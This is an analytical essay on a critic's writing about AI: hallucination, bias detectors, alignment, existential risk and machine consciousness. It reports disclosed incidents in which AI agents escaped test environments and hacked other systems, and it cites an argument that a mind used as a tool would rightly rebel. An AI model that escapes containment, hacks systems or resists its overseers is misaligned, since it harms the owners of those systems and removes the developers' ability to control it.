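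Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, attribute the errors partly to facts that follow no pattern. If a person's birthday appears only once in the training text, a model can't work it out from other people's birthdays, so a model trained only to imitate text will get many such questions wrong. This agrees with Williams, but they also blame the way developers grade models. Most tests give no points for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses will outscore one that admits ignorance.

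They propose penalizing wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong one loses three and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing improves the expected score only when the model is more than 75 percent likely to be right. They conclude that hallucinations aren't inevitable, because a model can decline to answer.

Current models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model guesses on questions that it fails to answer correctly. The firm reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). A month earlier, it had reported 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Both figures leave out every question the model got right, so they aren't overall error rates. But fabrication can't be a fixed property of LLMs if one model guesses at about fifteen times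 the rate of another.

Williams allows that companies can "minimize" fabrication, and says only that they will never stop it completely. That weaker claim is correct, because even 4 percent isn't zero, but it is much less alarming. Doctors and encyclopedias make mistakes too, so a user needs to know the error rate for the task at hand and whether anyone will catch the errors.

### Search, checkable answers and proofs

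Williams's description of how the systems work is partly out of date. According to American Scientist's summary of *Bias Optimizers*, GPTs cannot "independently seek out new information" that contradicts their assumptions, but chatbots now routinely search the web. Search doesn't guarantee a good answer, though, and Williams points to dangerous errors in the AI summaries that Google puts above its search results.

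Developers now also train models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems and programming tasks. They reward the model only when its answer is correct or its program passes the tests. For this part of the training, it is no longer accurate to say that the model is designed only to produce what a user will accept.

Mathematics gives the clearest results. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best solution to certain hard problems. The company included a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Fluent wording does not affect this check. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

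That is hard to reconcile with Williams's 2026 claim that AI only points to the past and is "fundamentally not suited" to telling us what might be, because a model trained on old text has produced mathematics that wasn't in that text.

The proofs don't refute everything Williams says about truth. The checker guarantees that they are correct, and would do so however indifferent to truth the model was. No equivalent exists for identifying mushrooms with a chatbot, let alone for deciding how much home care somebody deserves. In those areas, his advice not to treat an answer's fluency as evidence that it is true is still sound.

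### AI-text detectors

Williams's best example of misplaced trust is software that supposedly identifies text written by AI. He argues that it wrongly flags non-native English speakers and neurodivergent people, because both may write in ways that seem formal or "robotic" to others.

The evidence of bias is stronger for people writing in a second language than for neurodivergent writers. *GPT Detectors Are Biased Against Non-Native English Writers* (Liang et al., 2023) reports that seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, more than half of the essays from an English test for foreign students, but rarely flagged essays by American eighth graders. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller range of words. For neurodivergent writers, Williams relies mostly on individual cases, including a false accusation against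 the Purdue researcher Rua Williams. Detectors have changed since 2023, so those error rates may no longer hold, and schools need current ones before they punish students based on a detector's result.

Watermarking avoids judging anyone's style. A developer slightly shifts the model's choice of words in a hidden pattern, which a matching program can later find. Williams reports that OpenAI had a method that was 99.9 percent accurate unless someone heavily edited the text, even though AI companies had called watermarking infeasible. He is right to be suspicious of that excuse. But watermarking works only if the developer takes part, and anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer can leave the watermark out.

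### What he would change

In *Bias Optimizers*, Williams asks for training data that comes from the public domain or from volunteers, with its origin recorded. Asking permission for each item is hardly practical when a model needs trillions of words, but a more modest version of the proposal is possible. In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, recorded its sources, and trained small models on it that performed about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size. These small models are far behind the best models of 2026, and people who chose an open license years ago may never have considered that their work could be used to train AI.

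Consent also wouldn't solve the problem of prejudice. Williams himself says the Enron emails are in the public domain. Many nineteenth-century books are too, and a developer could legally use them even though they contain plenty of racism.

The easiest of his proposals is a regulation requiring companies to disclose that their systems are bullshit engines and not "truth-telling machines". Such a notice would cost companies almost nothing, but users would soon learn to ignore it. Error rates for particular tasks would be more useful. Wilson and colleagues propose a one-page "report card" that gives the likely harm from a system and how uncertain the estimate is. They haven't tested whether it helps people make decisions. Researchers would also first have to report variability more often, because 21 of the 28 sets of fairness results that Wilson and colleagues reviewed gave no measure of it.

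Williams also wants to build software that does a form of bracketing, the practice of examining one's own expectations. A model would constantly recheck its associations and look for alternatives. He admits this would be difficult and would always leave some bias. The "use no bias" instruction is a crude version of this idea, and it worked surprisingly well on loan approvals. Glazko and colleagues reduced the bias in their résumé rankings by giving a customized version of ChatGPT material on disability justice. But telling a model to avoid bias doesn't settle what counts as fair, and Tripathy and Buckmann's results suggest that a model can behave better while keeping the underlying association.

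Last, Williams proposes that marginalized people should be "design leaders" instead of test subjects. Companies could do this now, since it requires no technical advance. An employer could, for instance, let disabled staff choose the tests for a résumé screener and refuse to buy one that fails. Williams offers no trial showing that this produces better systems. Companies would also have to give up some control over what they buy and sell, which is probably a bigger obstacle than any of the engineering.

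## The beliefs behind AGI, existential risk and conscious machines

In *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic…* (2023), Williams traces the way companies build AI to beliefs that he considers religious, though many who hold them would deny that they are. He says early AI researchers wanted an intellect without a body, emotions or social life, which would carry out their wishes at the speed of thought. He compares such an intellect to an angel, a messenger that acts as an extension of its sender's will. What they built reminds him more of a djinni, the shape-changing spirit of Islamic tradition that people trap and force to grant wishes.

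Williams compares AI systems to djinn. He suggests that when a wish goes wrong, the djinni has granted it as completely as it would for itself, and the human hadn't understood what they were asking for. This is a kinder reading than the belief that djinn twist wishes out of revenge. Similarly, an AI system that seems to malfunction may be doing "too well" what people taught it. Williams adds that companies work this magic on people without their consent, and he calls such magic a curse.

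The history behind the angel is shaky. Williams says neither of the two main camps in early AI research thought bodies were important. But Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in the cybernetics movement, built small wheeled robots in the late 1940s to study how simple creatures behave. The djinni is a better idea, and people who fear that AI could destroy humanity use almost the same one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. A powerful machine could easily pursue a badly stated goal, as Russell worries, and also learn the prejudices of whoever states the goal, as Williams worries.

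### The singularity, uploading and Roko's Basilisk

Williams made the religious comparison as a joke in an appendix to his dissertation, an imagined conversation that runs from René Descartes in 1637 to the present. Descartes separates the mind from the body. The mathematician John von Neumann suggests slowing down before technology reaches a "singularity", a point beyond which people can no longer direct it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil hears this as a promise that people will upload their minds and become "immortal cyborg AI Gods". By the end, technology companies mock engineers who think an AI might have a soul, while discussing how to upload minds into an eternal digital structure. Some STS scholars say it's all "a little eugenics-y" and ask whether anyone has sought out disabled people who work on this, and the disabled people laugh.

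Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that the singularity would come in 2045, and that the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. Williams objects in his dissertation that nobody has established what "human intelligence" is, so it's unclear what Kurzweil is multiplying.

He also accuses Kurzweil and others of turning an observation by the chip engineer Gordon Moore into a law. In 1965 Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would grow from about 64 to 65,000 in ten years, which requires doubling every year. Williams gives the rate as every 18 months, which would have produced only about 6,500. The correct history supports his argument better, because Moore slowed his prediction to a doubling every two years in 1975, and a law of nature wouldn't have needed revising.

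Williams is less convincing on uploading. He argues that it requires a mind that can exist apart from its body, as Descartes thought the soul could, and calls it a roundabout form of "ensoulment". But many people who think uploading is possible don't believe in souls. They think a mind is a pattern of physical activity that another physical system could reproduce, much as a phone can play a song first released on vinyl. Williams has reasons to suspect that the pattern depends too closely on a living body for any copy to work. If he is right, their belief in uploading is a scientific mistake rather than a disguised religion.

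The dialogue also alludes to Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user named Roko posted in 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI. Suppose a benevolent superintelligence will exist one day. It could save more lives the sooner it arrived, so it would want people in the past to have hurried to build it. It couldn't reach those people, but it could simulate them and torture the copies of anyone who knew it might exist and didn't help. Anyone who foresees this today has a reason to help, but the machine would have no reason to punish people who had never heard of the idea, because they couldn't have responded to the threat. By this argument, reading about the idea puts a person in danger, which is why people named it after a mythical monster that kills with its gaze.

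Williams has his "Tech Bros" conclude that a superintelligence probably exists already and hates you, so you should "try to build it/never think about it, just in case". His philosophers of religion then ask whether someone has combined Pascal's wager with Anselm's ontological argument. Pascal argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet. Anselm argued that the greatest conceivable being must exist, because existing is greater than not existing.

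The comparison with Pascal is a good one because both arguments use enormous stakes to turn a small probability into an overwhelming reason. Both also fail in the same way, since anyone can imagine a rival god, or a rival machine that tortures the people who *did* help. The Basilisk's threat is also hard to believe because torture can't change what people did before the machine existed. The machine would gain nothing by carrying out the threat unless it followed a disputed theory of rational choice.

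LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for years, but later said he had never thought the argument worked. The episode suggests that self-described rationalists can arrive at an idea much like hell. It is weak evidence about most people who worry about AI, whose usual arguments don't involve punishment by a future AI.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call beliefs like these TESCREAL in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are, roughly, beliefs that technology will transform humanity and, in some versions, spread it through space. "Rationalism" here means the movement around LessWrong. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the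 most good with their time and money, and longtermists give great moral weight to people who may live in the far future.

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share members and funders, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and together drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks. They also object on engineering grounds that an AGI can't be properly tested for safety, because nobody can specify everything it is for.

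Williams doesn't use the word TESCREAL in the magic essay, *Bias Optimizers* or his 2026 chapter, so there is little evidence that he accepts the whole thesis. But he had already made part of the argument in 2022. He drew on Joshua Earle, who traces a line from animal breeding through forced sterilization to the transhumanist hope of modifying the body without limit. Williams adds that eugenicists believed in one right kind of mind, and that tests of machine intelligence repeat this assumption. He criticizes transhumanists and believers in the singularity there, but the argument doesn't cover effective altruism or longtermism, which matter more to the debate about existential risk.

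Transhumanism has at least one prominent link to eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularized the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. The implications of this link are much less clear.

People in the TESCREAL bundle disagree about whether anyone should build AGI soon. Kurzweil looks forward to it, Yudkowsky wants governments to stop it, and many effective altruists take little interest in AI and donate to buy malaria nets. Gebru and Torres can reply that the enthusiasts and the doomsayers both expect AGI to decide humanity's future, which is true of many of them. But people who share that expectation can still disagree about whether to build AGI, and that disagreement matters to the people it would affect.

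An idea's origins also don't show that it's false. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, two leading eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, and researchers now use statistics to detect racial bias in software. Williams says it doesn't matter whether believers in the singularity are right, because their beliefs have directed decades of money and attention. This is reasonable if he is explaining how AI research took its present shape, but someone deciding whether to prepare for a catastrophe needs to know whether the prediction is right.

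Critics also complain that talk of the far future distracts from present harm. Williams cites Gebru and the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell, who made this complaint about the debate over conscious AI. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Research funding may be different, since money spent on one problem can't be spent on the other.

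### Hype, a pause and the 2026 incidents

Williams also objects that talk of godlike machines serves companies' commercial interests, which is also why he uses scare quotes. Claiming that a product is very powerful helps a company sell it, and claiming that nobody can control it gives the company an excuse when it hurts someone. Critics who repeat either claim add to the "criti-hype". In his 2026 chapter, he adds that companies present the technology as inevitable, which lets each one argue that it should build it before its competitors or China do.

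In June 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, provided a good test of this suspicion. *AI Is Not Neutral* (2026), by the academic network HASTAC, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the "$1 trillion startup" had urged a global pause in AI development because models were close to being able to improve without human intervention. HASTAC asked what "improve" meant, and for whom. Anthropic was certainly advertising its product by saying it could nearly improve itself, but it was also asking for a pause that would limit what it could sell next. A warning can be both true and good advertising, so the company's motives can't settle whether this one is true.

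Evidence of what AI systems have done is more useful. In December 2026 Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

This is strong evidence against the idea that companies merely invent dangerous abilities. The companies themselves disclosed that the agents reached systems outside the tests, and in doing so admitted that their safeguards had failed. A critic who cites such a disclosure isn't spreading criti-hype. Hacking a system is far less extreme than wiping out humanity, but these incidents make it hard to dismiss loss of control as a fantasy.

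The incidents make the other half of Williams's charge, about responsibility, more important. A company that says its agent "escaped" can sound like a bystander, but its own staff trained the agent, gave it tools and built the test environment that failed to contain it. Williams tends to treat "no control" and "no responsibility" as a single excuse. But a company may be telling the truth when it says it lost control of an agent and still be responsible for what the agent does, just as a zoo is responsible for what its escaped tiger does.

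Williams doesn't always play down what AI can do. In *Failures of "AI" Promise*, a post on his blog A Future Worth Thinking About, he cites research showing that chatbots are extremely persuasive to voters, and that the more persuasive ones are less accurate. He warns that this makes them ideal for authoritarian propaganda. He bases his claim about this dangerous capability on researchers' measurements rather than a sales pitch. By the same standard, he should take the hacking incidents seriously.

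In a 2023 open letter, described in The Hill's *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI*, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause work on AI more powerful than GPT-4. That summer Williams wrote, without naming the letter, that building AI differently would take more than a "pause". He said it would also take honesty from developers about what their systems do, real regulation and a change of values.

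A pause at the level of GPT-4 would have left every biased résumé screener and benefits formula running, but governments could use the time to write the regulations Williams wants, so this isn't a reason to oppose a pause. Elsewhere he would go further than the letter did. In his blog post, he demands that people deal with AI's demonstrated harms before schools and workplaces adopt it, which amounts to a pause on use. In his dissertation, he allows that a just form of AI may be impossible, in which case he would get rid of AI.

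### Is AI already aligned?

Researchers who worry about losing control of AI usually call the problem "alignment". Williams argued in 2026 that AI already matches human values, and that the problem "is not and never has been" that AI is out of step with them. He considers those values badly under-examined and often terrible, and his list of them includes racism, ableism, speed, control and power over others.

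Alignment researchers often use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean that a system tries to do what its developers or users intend. Suppose an employer asks for a résumé screener that ignores race and gets one that favors white applicants. Williams would say the screener is aligned with human values, because it reflects the values in old hiring records. An alignment researcher would call it misaligned, because the employer asked for something else. If a bigoted employer had wanted exactly that result, the researcher would have to call the same screener aligned, at least with its owner. Further progress on alignment in this narrow sense would only make it follow that employer's wishes more closely.

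Williams has found a gap in the narrow definition, though alignment researchers know about it. In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, distinguished the technical problem of getting values into a system from the moral problem of choosing those values.

"Never has been" is also too strong. An agent that leaves its test environment and hacks someone else's system has probably done something nobody at the company wanted. Williams could answer that, as with the djinni, people rewarded the agent for finishing tasks and it went too far to finish one. That may be right, but there would still be a gap between what people wanted and what they got, which alignment researchers are trying to close.

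### Machine minds

Williams has little trust in claims about present AI, but he is open to the idea of conscious machines. In *What It's Like to Be a Bot* (Real Life, 2018), he starts from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's argument that humans can't know what it is like to be a bat because they lack a bat's body and senses. Williams thinks the same would hold for a bot that perceived the world through cameras, voltmeters and pressure sensors. It wouldn't be a better or worse human, just as humans aren't better or worse chimpanzees.

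Williams says the essay grew out of his work at the SRI workshops in 2017. He coordinated the meetings, took 405 pages of notes and gave three talks, one on Daoism and machine consciousness. Williams singles out the final report's passage on "meat chauvinism", the charge that people project concerns from their own biology onto technology. A conscious machine might matter morally for different reasons than animals do.

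His list of *Publications* (2024) also includes a paper for a 2019 symposium at Stanford on conscious AI, *Consciousness and Conscious Machines: What's At Stake?* He answers that question in his later dissertation, where he argues that every definition of consciousness has excluded some living people, so a strict test for machines would also reinforce prejudice against humans.

He gives an example of how expectations distort such judgments. One listener praised a piece of music without knowing that a computer program called Emily Howell had composed it. Six months later, the listener heard a recording of the same concert at a lecture about the program, and said the music was pretty but lacked "heart or soul or depth".

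This openness can fit with his skepticism about present systems. Williams says that AI systems can't care about facts "so far as they are currently constructed", which leaves room for later machines that could. He also separates the possibility of a conscious machine from a company's claim to have made one. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, and Google put him on leave. Williams advised skepticism toward any company that claims to have created consciousness, since it has something to sell. But he noted that a Google vice president, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, had written days earlier that AI was moving "towards consciousness" and drew far less ridicule than Lemoine. Williams suspects that Google liked the suggestion of consciousness but didn't want to face what it would owe a conscious machine.

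His method for recognizing a mind is harder to reconcile with his other views. In 2018 he wrote that if a bot describes its experience in an internally consistent way, "there's a good chance we're dealing with a mind", and that people should start by believing it. But a large language model has learned from an enormous number of human descriptions of experience and can produce a consistent one on request. If it is a bullshit engine, its reports about its feelings are no more reliable than anything else it says. Williams did warn that people can make bots lie about their experiences, but even if nobody intended to deceive, a language model could give the same report whether or not it felt anything.

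He therefore needs evidence besides the machine's own statements, and he rejects the idea of a single test. Researchers who study animals don't rely on one either. Before Britain recognized crabs and octopuses as sentient in a 2022 law, scientists had weighed several kinds of evidence, such as whether an animal tends its wounds or will give up something it wants in order to avoid injury. Similar evidence would be harder to interpret in a machine that has learned to imitate people, but it wouldn't depend entirely on the machine's statements.

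Williams also predicts that a mind treated as a tool "will likely rebel", and suggests in the dissertation that it would be right to. He thinks people are more likely to create AGI by accident than on purpose. He told WIRED UK that a corporate race to build the best threat-analysis algorithms would probably produce systems that treat the world as a "zero-sum game". These views are much closer to the fears of existential-risk researchers than his remarks on hype suggest. The prediction of rebellion also fits badly with his point about bats. People resent servitude partly because they have their own lives to lead, and a mind very different from ours might not. He partly concedes this when he says that a free mind must be able to choose to remain a servant.

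In 2016 a draft report for the European Parliament proposed treating some robots as "electronic persons". Williams counted three mentions of personhood and nearly thirty of legal liability, and the only specific obligation he found was to compensate for any damage the robot caused. A company could use such a law to shift the blame onto its product, an excuse he objects to everywhere else. But the law could protect a machine without making it liable for damage. Many countries forbid people to torture dogs and still make the owner pay when a dog bites someone.
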